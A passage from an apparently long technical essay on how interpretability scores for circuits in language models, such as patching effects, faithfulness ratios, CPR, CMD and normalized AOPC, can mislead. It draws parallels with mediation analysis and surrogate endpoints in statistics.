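| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9, which copies the right name to the output, has the largest denoising effect of any head, but its noising effect is nearly 90% smaller. The effect of L9H6 changes sign between the two methods. Restoring this head in a corrupted run shifts the output toward the right name, and so does ablating it in a clean run.

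L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern. L8H6 is one of four S-Inhibition heads, which keep the Name Movers from copying the repeated name, and L5H5 supplies information that these heads use. Restoring either one in a corrupted run does almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and the rest of the mechanism isn't active. Ablating either one in a clean run causes a drop of more than a logit.

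Across the circuit's 26 heads, the published denoising and noising effects have a rank correlation of only 0.17. Neither ranking is reliable by itself. The top 26 heads by denoising effect include only one of the nine heads that detect or pass on the repetition, while the top 26 by noising effect include all nine. Four backup heads that resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. The denoising effects also vary widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the size of the mean for 22 of the 26 heads.

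A negative interaction does not identify which other components are compensating. If the backup heads were compensating for the Name Movers, ablating all three Name Movers should increase the backups' noising effects. Among the backups with a negative interaction, four most resemble Name Movers, and for three of those the ablation changed the noising effect by at most 0.02. The noising effect of another backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction is only −0.07.

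Some of the apparent backup comes from a harmful head becoming less harmful. L10H7 normally lowers the logit difference by about 1.25, but it raises it by 0.27 when the Name Movers are ablated. Ablating the Name Movers therefore reduces the logit difference by about 1.5 less than it would if L10H7 had been ablated first. L10H7 also depends on the S-Inhibition heads. When L8H6 is ablated, L10H7 lowers the logit difference by only 0.62, half the usual amount. A figure such as "this head removes a third of the effect" would be correct only for one state of the other heads.

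### A circuit with 129% of the effect

Interactions also occur between groups of components. On the same prompts, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. If the total effect is the drop from ablating all 144 heads, the circuit's share is 129%. The noising effects of the 26 heads, measured one at a time, sum to 5.66, or 154% of that total.

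Neither a small denominator nor averaging explains this, because ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* had reported a similar result for connections instead of heads.

The explanation is that the effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so they then push the model towards the wrong name. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the circuit and the other heads. Apart from rounding, the circuit's effect, the other heads' effect and the interaction (4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52) add up to the total of 3.68.

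The circuit's share depends on the order of removal:

| Order of ablation | Circuit's share | Other heads' share |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 129% | −29% |
| Other heads first | 61% | 39% |

Both rows sum to 100% because each divides the same total effect into two steps. The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit first, so it corresponds to the 61%. This figure isn't comparable with the published 87%, which comes from a different formula and mean ablation. A test of whether the model needs the circuit ablates the circuit first, so it corresponds to the 129%. A researcher who ran both tests and read each result as a share of the total effect would get two incompatible shares for the same circuit, 61% and 129%.

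Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in GPT-2 small on the year-completion task. Mean-ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the difference between the average logits of later and earlier years by 0.374, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The individual effects are 34% and 47% of the joint effect, which leaves about 20% unaccounted for, because each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated.

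Removing these ambiguities would require testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations doubles with each component added. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suggest treating the interaction as information about how components work together. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which makes the same case in medicine, where analysts often regard interaction as a nuisance.

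### The proportion mediated

Psychologists and epidemiologists have long reported a share of this kind, which they call the proportion mediated. Suppose that an exercise programme raises fitness by a, that each unit of fitness improves mood by b, and that the programme also changes mood by c′ in ways unrelated to fitness. If these effects are linear,

proportion mediated = a·b / (a·b + c′).

With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c′ = 0.3, fitness accounts for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the programme's effect on mood. If the programme also tires people out, so that c′ is −0.15, the effect through fitness is still 0.2, but its share of the total becomes 0.2/0.05 = 400%. If c′ is −0.3, the share is −200%. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs like this, statisticians call it inconsistent mediation, and it corresponds to the opposing components in a language model.

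The formula assumes that the programme and fitness don't interact. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which this kind of assumption fails badly. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. The drug is useless without the activated protein, so its direct effect is zero. The protein is useless without the drug, so the indirect effect is also zero, and the entire benefit comes from the interaction.

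In a drug trial, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done with the drug but without the protein's response to it, so the analysis has to rely on assumptions about the missing outcomes. A researcher studying a neural network can run all four combinations on the same prompt and calculate the interaction exactly.

### Sample sizes

Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer (1995), in *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures*, simulated 64 combinations of true effects with samples of 10 to 5,000 people. The different formulas for the standard error of the indirect effect agreed closely in most cases with samples of about 50 or more. Accurate estimates of the proportion mediated required at least 500 people. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect, a·b/c′, didn't stabilize until the sample reached 2,000, even with continuous variables.

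*Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) compared both ratios with the indirect effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. In models with one intermediate variable, this standardized effect became less biased and more precise as the sample grew. The proportion mediated did not improve consistently, and its confidence intervals didn't always become narrower. However, none of the measures was badly biased when the direct effect was medium or large and the sample had at least 500 people. The standardized effect also involves division, but its denominator is rarely close to zero.

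The figure of 500 doesn't carry over to prompts, because it depends on the effect sizes and the variation between people in these simulations. The number of standard errors between the gap and zero is still a better guide for a patching experiment.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians developed a similar share for surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a slower outcome. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate explains:

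proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the surrogate) / (unadjusted effect).

In a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men, the drug changed the log-odds of coronary heart disease by −0.261. After adjustment for the men's cholesterol levels at one year, the effect was −0.131, so cholesterol explained 50% of it. The 95% confidence interval for this share, from Fieller's method, ran from 7% to 591%. The unadjusted effect was only 2.1 standard errors from zero.

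Freedman and colleagues concluded that a reasonably precise estimate requires a total effect of at least four times its standard error. Suppose that a surrogate truly explains the whole effect and that the adjusted and unadjusted estimates have a correlation of 0.9. A study with a total effect of four standard errors then has a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters. At eight standard errors, the second figure is still only 73%. Freedman later ran simulations in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio* (2001) and found that Fieller's method outperformed the delta method, but expected the ratio to be of limited use in clinical trials.

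The proportion explained also depends on the scale. If adjusting for the surrogate lowers a log odds ratio from 2 to 1, the surrogate explains 50% of the effect on the log-odds scale, but 73% if the effect is measured as the odds ratio minus 1. Freedman and colleagues admit that the choice between the two scales is often somewhat arbitrary.

Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, object that the proportion explained is not a proportion. They construct a case in which a treatment has the same effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome, and in which the surrogate and the treatment together predict each patient's outcome without error. The surrogate and the outcome differ only in that random variation between patients is λ times as large in the outcome. The proportion explained then equals λ, which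 can be any positive number, such as 0.3 or 3.

Their results from real trials were hardly better:

| Condition | Proportion explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related loss of vision | 0.61 | −0.19 to 1.41 |
| Ovarian cancer | 1.34 | 0.73 to 1.95 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.51 | −4.97 to 5.99 |
| Schizophrenia, first dataset | 0.81 | 0.46 to 1.67 |
| Schizophrenia, second dataset | −0.94 | Unbounded |

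Researchers designed the last trial to show that one daily dose of a drug was equivalent to the same amount split into two doses, and it had almost no treatment effect to divide by. In the ovarian cancer result, by contrast, the surrogate was survival without progression of the disease. Other measures showed that it predicted overall survival very well, so the score of 1.34 does not mean that the surrogate was poor.

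### When to leave the proportion out

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* finds that more than a third of the studies it reviewed reported the proportion mediated, including 21 papers with fewer than 500 participants. It recommends against reporting this proportion when the sample is that small, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, or when the underlying effects are too small to matter. In these cases it recommends reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead.

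The software package *manymome* enforces part of this advice by calculating the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign. Freedman and colleagues first test whether the treatment and the surrogate interact, and stop if the interaction is statistically significant. Molenberghs and colleagues agree that the proportion explained becomes hard to define when there is an interaction.

The heads of the IOI circuit would fail both checks, since some push the model away from the right answer and many have interactions larger than their pure effects. The advice about small effects also applies to patching. A head that accounts for all of a 0.02-logit gap has a share of 100%, although a change of 0.02 logits shifts the odds between the two names by only 2%.

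## Comparing scores across tasks, models and methods

Suppose circuit A scores 0.8 on a task with a gap of 0.5 logits, while circuits B and C score 0.6 and 0.9 on a task with a gap of 5 logits. Multiplying each score by its task's gap gives the amount the circuit restores, and the rest of the gap is its shortfall.

| Circuit | Gap | Score | Restored amount | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
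| B | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A has a higher score than B but restores much less. A restores 0.4 logits, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.5, while B restores 3.0 logits, which multiplies them by 20. C has a higher score than A and restores more, but A's output is closer to that of its own model.

The score measures how much of a model's response to the altered prompt a circuit reproduces. The restored amount measures how strongly the circuit affects the answer, and the shortfall measures how far the circuit's output is from the model's. The scores also differ in precision. If every numerator and gap has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the standard error is 0.26 for A's score and 0.02 for B's, so A's lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

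### Standardized and simple effect sizes

Statisticians have a similar disagreement about standardized effects, which they obtain by dividing an effect by the spread of the data. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) attacked the practice in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect*. A regression coefficient b is the change in an outcome for each unit of a cause. The standardized coefficient is

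b · (standard deviation of the cause) / (standard deviation of the outcome).

Suppose each extra gram of salt a day raises blood pressure by 1 unit in two towns, and blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 units in both. If salt intake has a standard deviation of 2 grams in one town and 4 in the other, the standardized coefficients are 0.2 and 0.4. Salt has the same effect in both towns, but the second coefficient is larger because salt intake varies more there. Two different effects can also produce the same standardized coefficient.

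Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, makes a related case about differences between groups, concluding that simple effect sizes are usually better for reporting and comparing results. A simple effect size is the difference in its original units, and a standardized one divides that difference by a standard deviation. If a therapy lowers a depression score by 5 points and the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standardized effect is 0.5. The same 5-point drop would give 1.0 in a sample of more similar patients, with a standard deviation of 5, and 0.35 with a less reliable questionnaire that doubled the original variance.

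The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that many units are arbitrary. If one trial measures depression on a scale from 0 to 63 and another uses a scale from 0 to 27, a 5-point difference doesn't mean the same thing in both. Researchers who combine the trials need a common scale, and the standard deviation provides a rough one. A compromise is to divide by a fixed standard deviation from a reference population, so that the scale doesn't change with each sample.

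This reply is strong for patching experiments that use different output measures, which is why Hanna and colleagues normalized their results. It is weaker for two tasks that both use the logit difference, because a logit is a unit of log-odds in every model. But equal changes in logits aren't always equally important, because a one-logit change matters more when the model is undecided.

The gap is also a worse denominator than a standard deviation, which is never negative and seldom close to zero. But the gap is more directly relevant to the question, since it is the effect the circuit is supposed to explain.

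### Percentage change from baseline

In many medical trials, researchers measure an outcome such as pain before and after treatment. In *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome in a controlled trial is statistically inefficient*, Vickers (2001) compared four ways of analysing such trials: the score after treatment, the change in points, the percentage change, and analysis of covariance, a regression that predicts the later score from the treatment and the baseline score.

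In Vickers's simulations, analysis of covariance had the most statistical power (the probability of detecting a real effect). Percentage change had the least, and its power was very sensitive to changes in variance.

Percentage change performs badly because it divides each patient's change by a noisy baseline measurement. Suppose two patients both have a true pain score of 50, which treatment lowers to 45. If their measured baselines are 40 and 60, their changes are +5 and −15 points, which average to the correct −5. Their percentage changes are +12.5% and −25%, which average to −6.25% instead of the correct −10%. Dividing by the baseline also tends to skew the data.

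If researchers want to report a percentage, Vickers advises them to analyse the scores by another method and then convert the result using the mean baseline. This is close to the ratio of means, because the division comes after the averaging.

Percentages are better justified when the treatment effect is proportional to the baseline. If a drug halves everyone's pain, "50%" describes the effect on every patient, while the drop in points depends on how much pain each patient started with. Researchers can then analyse the logarithms of the scores, which turn equal ratios into equal differences. Logarithms can't be used for gaps that may be zero or negative. Proportionality is also not a safe assumption in patching, since Wu and colleagues found that a circuit's error tends to grow more slowly than the gap.

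The parallel is only partial, because the gap on a given prompt doesn't vary between measurements as a patient's baseline does.

### Ratios that share a denominator

Dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity can make them correlated. Karl Pearson described the problem in 1897, in *On a form of spurious correlation which may arise when indices are used in the measurement of organs*. He imagined bones from many skeletons, sorted at random into sets of one thigh bone, one shin bone and one upper arm bone, so that the lengths within a set are unrelated. If a biologist divides the lengths of the two leg bones by the length of the arm bone, the two ratios have a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5, because a shorter arm bone raises both.

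For unrelated quantities with moderate variation, the correlation is approximately

v(d)² / √((v(1)² + v(d)²) · (v(2)² + v(d)²)),

where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, for the denominator d and the numerators 1 and 2. If all three vary equally, this is 0.5. Now suppose that a researcher compares two circuit-finding methods over many tasks. The restored amounts vary by 20% and are unrelated, while the gaps vary by 40%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then about 0.8, even though neither method's restored amount predicts the other's.

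*Spurious correlation and the fallacy of the ratio standard revisited* (Kronmal, 1993) extended the warning to regression. One of its examples is Jerzy Neyman's invented data on storks and births. Counties with more storks per woman also have more babies per woman, because both rates divide by the number of women. Kronmal recommends using the undivided quantities and including the denominator in the regression as a separate variable.

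The main reply came from Edwin Kuh and John Meyer, who argued in a 1955 paper on economic data that a correlation between ratios isn't spurious if the hypothesis is about the ratios themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether two methods recover similar fractions of each gap can therefore correlate their scores, but the result isn't evidence that the methods find similar mechanisms.

### CPR and CMD

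The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares methods for finding circuits rather than single circuits. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark takes circuits of ten sizes from the ranking: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. Plotting the two-point score f against the circuit's size k gives a curve, which two numbers summarize:

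- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f(k) dk. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk. Zero is best.

Mueller and colleagues use two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, which CPR favours. Others wanted to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones, and CMD is meant for that aim. Wu and Barez derived their clipped score for single questions from CMD.

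The benchmark calculates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Because the circuit sizes are unevenly spaced, the circuit with half of the model gets 40% of the weight and the full model gets 25%, while the five smallest circuits together get about 3%. A useless ranking that scores 0 at every size up to 50% still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the line from 0 at half of the model to 1 at the full model forms a triangle with area 0.25. Random rankings in the benchmark get almost exactly these values on several tasks.

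### How the gap affects both scores

For one model and task, the circuits of every size have the same gap. The division therefore comes out of the integral:

CPR = (average of m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

CMD = (average of |m(G) − m(C)|) / |m(G) − m(∅)|,

where the averages are over circuit sizes. Averaging over ten sizes doesn't reduce an error in the gap, because the same error affects all of them.

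Suppose every circuit smaller than the full model truly restores the whole gap, so CPR should be 1 and CMD 0. Suppose also that, by chance, a sample of prompts puts the full model's logit difference 0.1 too low or too high but does not affect the circuits' values.

| True gap | Gap in the sample | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
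| 5 | 5.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An error in the gap can raise or lower CPR, but it always raises the CMD of a perfect ranking. In practice, the circuits' errors would partly follow the model's, which would reduce these effects.

The benchmark's gaps are large partly because it uses only models that do reasonably well on a task, and because most of its altered prompts push the model towards a different answer. IOI and arithmetic have 1,000 test prompts each, but the simplest multiple-choice task has only 50, so its gap is probably the least certain.

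Dividing by the gap can't change the order of two methods tested on the same model, task and prompts, because both scores have the same divisor. The gap matters when scores are averaged over tasks. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports average CPRs over 11 combinations of model and task. Its new method, GIM, averages 2.13, against 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. GIM is ahead in all 11 combinations, so no reweighting of the tasks could reverse that result.

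Other comparisons in the same results are less robust. A second version of integrated gradients averages 1.30 and plain attribution patching 0.93, but the latter scores higher in four of the 11. If the gaps in those four were more than about eight times as large as the others, dividing the total restored amount by the total gap would put plain attribution patching ahead.

### Scores above 1 and harmful components

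CPR has no upper limit. A method that ranks helpful components first and harmful ones last produces circuits that outperform the model, and every point above 1 adds to the area. On IOI with Gemma-2 2B, GIM has a CPR of 3.54. The full model always contributes 0.25 to that figure, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average score of about 4.4. Such a result shows that the method separates helpful from harmful components well, but not that the circuits behave like the model.

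CMD penalizes overshoot without limit. A circuit that restores nothing is 1 away from the target, while one with a score of 3 is 2 away. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its search method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. The average CMD was 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution (the sums of 1 − CMD were 9.1 and 1.0). By this measure Matryoshka Attribution did worse than a useless ranking would, although its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's did.

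Edin and colleagues raise a different objection, that CMD penalizes a method for correctly detecting harmful components. To calculate CMD, researchers usually rank components by the absolute value of their importance, so a strongly harmful component enters the circuit early. This lowers the circuit's score and raises its CMD.

Whether this happens depends on the other components. In the following examples, the effects add up to a gap of 2 and each component makes up an equal share of the model. One method detects every effect correctly, while the other misses the harmful component and ranks it last.

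| Effects of the components | CMD if the method detects the harmful component | CMD if the method misses it |
|---|---|---|
| −3, +2, +2, +1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| +3, −2, +1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the harmful component has the largest effect, so it enters the circuit alone and takes the score to −1.5. The method that missed it has a lower CMD, so the objection is correct here. It doesn't hold for CMD in general, because in the second row a larger helpful component is already in the circuit, and adding the harmful one reduces the overshoot. CPR can't give the better method a higher score in either row, because ranking by signed importance puts the harmful component last whether or not the method detected it.

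The weight a summary score gives to large circuits can also decide a comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One shows recovery of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at 0 until the circuit contains about 1% of the model and then rises above 1. Their alternative summary, the circuit recognition score, counts values above 1 as 1 and spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%.

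| Summary | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The new score suits researchers who want small circuits. But it is capped at 1, so it can't distinguish a circuit that matches the model from one that exceeds it several times over. It also divides by the same gap as the old score, and the cap limits only errors that push scores above 1.

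### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports both scores for a competition that used the benchmark's private test prompts. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the results cover five of them. One team combined the rankings from several existing methods. Another resampled the training prompts to remove connections whose effects kept changing sign, then chose a mix of the most helpful connections and the strongest of either sign. The third scored entire paths through the model.

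These are the results for two existing methods and two entries:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI: CPR | GPT-2 small, IOI: CMD | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice: CPR | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Combined rankings (hybrid version) | 2.43 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Resampling and mixed signs | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 0.45 |

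Overall, the hybrid of several rankings did best on CPR, and the resampling entry did especially well on CMD. Of the 21 CPRs published for the entries, 18 are above 1. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the methods have clearly different CPRs, but all five entries have CMDs of 0.02 or 0.03, which are too close to rank. On the multiple-choice task, the resampling entry has the highest CPR of the three methods in the table and by far the worst CMD (0.45 against 0.09). The task has only 50 test questions, so a small difference in either score would mean little, but this difference in CMD is large.

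A method's CPR and CMD can describe different circuits. Researchers rank by signed importance for CPR and by absolute importance for CMD, so one set of importance values produces two sets of circuits. This is how the IOI results can include a CPR of 2.43 alongside a CMD of 0.03. A single set of circuits couldn't have both, because with a CPR of 2.43 its scores would be at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. A method with a high CPR and a low CMD therefore hasn't necessarily found any circuit that is good by both standards.

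*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD but not CPR when it tests its preferred attribution method, RelP, on five tasks with Llama-3.1 8B. RelP has the lowest CMD on three of the tasks, including two ties, but its average of 0.08 is the same as that of plain attribution patching. These results don't show how well RelP separates helpful from harmful connections; CPR would be more informative about that.

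### Rescaling by attainable limits

The best evidence in favour of normalizing comes from research on input attributions, which rate how much each word of a text contributed to a model's output. To test the ratings, researchers mask the words one after another and record how far the output falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ (f(x) − f(x with the first i words masked)),

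where f is the model's output, N is the number of words and the sum runs over i from 1 to N. When the words with the highest ratings go first, a high AOPC is good, and researchers call the result comprehensiveness. When the words with the lowest ratings go first, a low AOPC is good, and the result is called sufficiency.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show that the range of possible scores depends on the model. They try every order of masking on four small models with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which all start at 1.

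| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Perfectly correct ratings have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input. The problem is even clearer in the last two models. In the "or" model, masking one input of a pair has no effect until the other is masked too, while in the "and" model, masking either one removes the pair's entire contribution. The worst possible masking order for the "and" model therefore scores higher than the best possible order for the "or" model.

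Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by these limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

After normalization, perfect ratings have a comprehensiveness of 1 for both of the first two models. Normalization can also change the order of imperfect ratings. For example, scores of 0.70 for the first model and 0.75 for the second become 0.80 and 0.73.

They tested the idea on twelve language models from the BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, with five datasets and eight attribution methods. For texts of up to 12 words, they tried every order. For longer texts, they used beam search, which builds an order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five at a time was enough on most datasets, but the news dataset needed 1,000. On short texts, beam search gave nearly the same rankings as the full search.

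The limits varied widely between real models too. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues then measured how far the rankings before and after normalization agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

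| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

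Normalization usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. All the methods share the same limits on any one text, so normalization can change their order only through averaging over texts. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared unnormalized scores across models, and argue that the conclusions of those studies may need to be re-examined. They recommend normalizing when comparing models or interpreting a single score, but not when ranking methods on one model.

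Some differences between models remained after normalization. With the attribution method DecompX, normalized comprehensiveness on the longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Unequal limits can't explain that difference. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the attribution methods' assumptions less well.

These results are a good reason to rescale scores before comparing models, but they don't justify dividing by just any gap. The limits are the lowest and highest scores that any order of masking can produce for a particular model and text. If the search finds them exactly, the normalized score must lie between 0 and 1. The full model and the empty circuit are only reference points, and a circuit can score above or below the range between them. That range also changes with the sample of prompts, whereas the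 limits for a given text are fixed.

Attainable limits can still be close together. If a linear model gives its four inputs weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the possible scores run only from 0.6175 to 0.6325. Normalization then turns a difference of 0.003 between two orders into 0.2, though both normalized scores must stay between 0 and 1. If the weights are all equal, every order gives the same score and the normalized value is undefined.

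Applying the same method to circuits would mean finding the best and worst scores that any circuit of a given size can achieve. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which allow about 10²⁸ different circuits of 26 heads. A search could examine only a tiny fraction of them, and a circuit that beat the best one found would again score above 1.

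## How the choice of score changes which components and circuits are selected

Researchers use scores to choose components as well as to describe them. The choice usually depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. If a wrong denominator doubles every percentage, readers are misled about the size of the effects, but the ten highest-scoring heads stay the same.

### When division can change the order

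If a researcher patches every head on the same prompts, averages each head's effect and divides all the averages by the same positive gap, the division doesn't change how the heads rank. An error in the gap doesn't affect the ranking either, as long as the gap stays positive. A negative gap reverses the ranking by signed score but not the ranking by absolute score.

Dividing every head's effect by the same gap doesn't change how the heads rank, so a rule that compares heads with each other, such as taking the top 20, selects the same heads before and after the division. So does selecting heads more than two standard deviations from the mean, because the mean and standard deviation are divided by the same number. A fixed cutoff can select different heads. With a cutoff of 0.1, a head with an effect of 0.3 logits passes if the gap is 2 logits (0.3/2 = 0.15) and fails if the gap is 4 (0.3/4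 = 0.075).

Dividing prompt by prompt can change the order, because each prompt has its own denominator:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Effect of head A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Effect of head B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Score of head A | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Score of head B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Head A has the larger mean effect, and it would still score higher (0.44 to 0.28) if the researcher divided each head's mean effect by the mean gap. Head B has the larger mean score because it restores half of a very small gap.

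Changing the output measure can also reverse the ranking of heads. On a single prompt with only two possible tokens, logit difference and probability always rank heads the same way, since one rises whenever the other does. They can disagree when effects are averaged over prompts. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0 on one prompt and −6 on a second. Patching head A raises the logit difference by 1 on the first prompt only, while patching head B raises it by 3 on the second only. Head B has three times the mean effect on logit difference, but head A has about five times the mean effect on probability. KL divergence can reverse the ranking even on one prompt. In the running example, a patch that raises the logit difference from 0 to 4 has a lower KL recovery than one that raises it to 1, because it overshoots the clean value of 2.

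A new reference point changes the ranking of components only if it changes their effects. Changing the empty circuit's value in the denominator rescales every score equally. Using a different ablation changes each component's effect, usually by a different factor, so it can change the ranking.

Some scores divide by a number that depends on the patch. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues used one in 2023 to find the layers that do arithmetic in GPT-J:

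½ · [(p_patched(right) − p_corrupted(right)) / p_corrupted(right) + (p_corrupted(wrong) − p_patched(wrong)) / p_patched(wrong)].

The denominator p_patched(wrong) differs from layer to layer. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with replaced numbers, they found an extremely sharp peak. They traced it to the other denominator, p_corrupted(right), which is the corrupted run's tiny probability for the right answer. If a patch raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and lowers the wrong answer's from 0.5 to 0.4, the two terms in the brackets are 99 and 0.25. On a single prompt, the tiny denominator scales up the right-answer term equally for all layers. But when scores are averaged over prompts, the prompts with the smallest corrupted probabilities can determine which layer ranks first.

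Errors in the size of scores can be nearly unrelated to errors in their ranking. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares KL scores calculated in different number formats with 64-bit scores calculated from the same logits, for 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. A score counts as wrong if it is negative or differs from the 64-bit score by more than 10%.

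| Number format | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 19.3% | 100% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 2.5% | 84.9% |

Most connections have tiny effects, so a search can still find nearly all of the important connections when most of its scores are wrong. BF16 produces the fewest wrong scores but changes the selection most, presumably because its errors fall on connections near the cutoff.

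### Heads detected in the IOI task

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how the output measure and the corruption method affect which heads are selected. They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 500 IOI prompts, corrupting only the second mention of the repeated name, and applied their cutoff of two standard deviations. The table shows how many heads they detected from each main class in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with the class size in brackets. Duplicate Token and Induction heads both help detect the repeated name.

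| Corruption | Output measure | Name Mover (3) | Negative Name Mover (2) | S-Inhibition (4) | Duplicate Token (2) | Induction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
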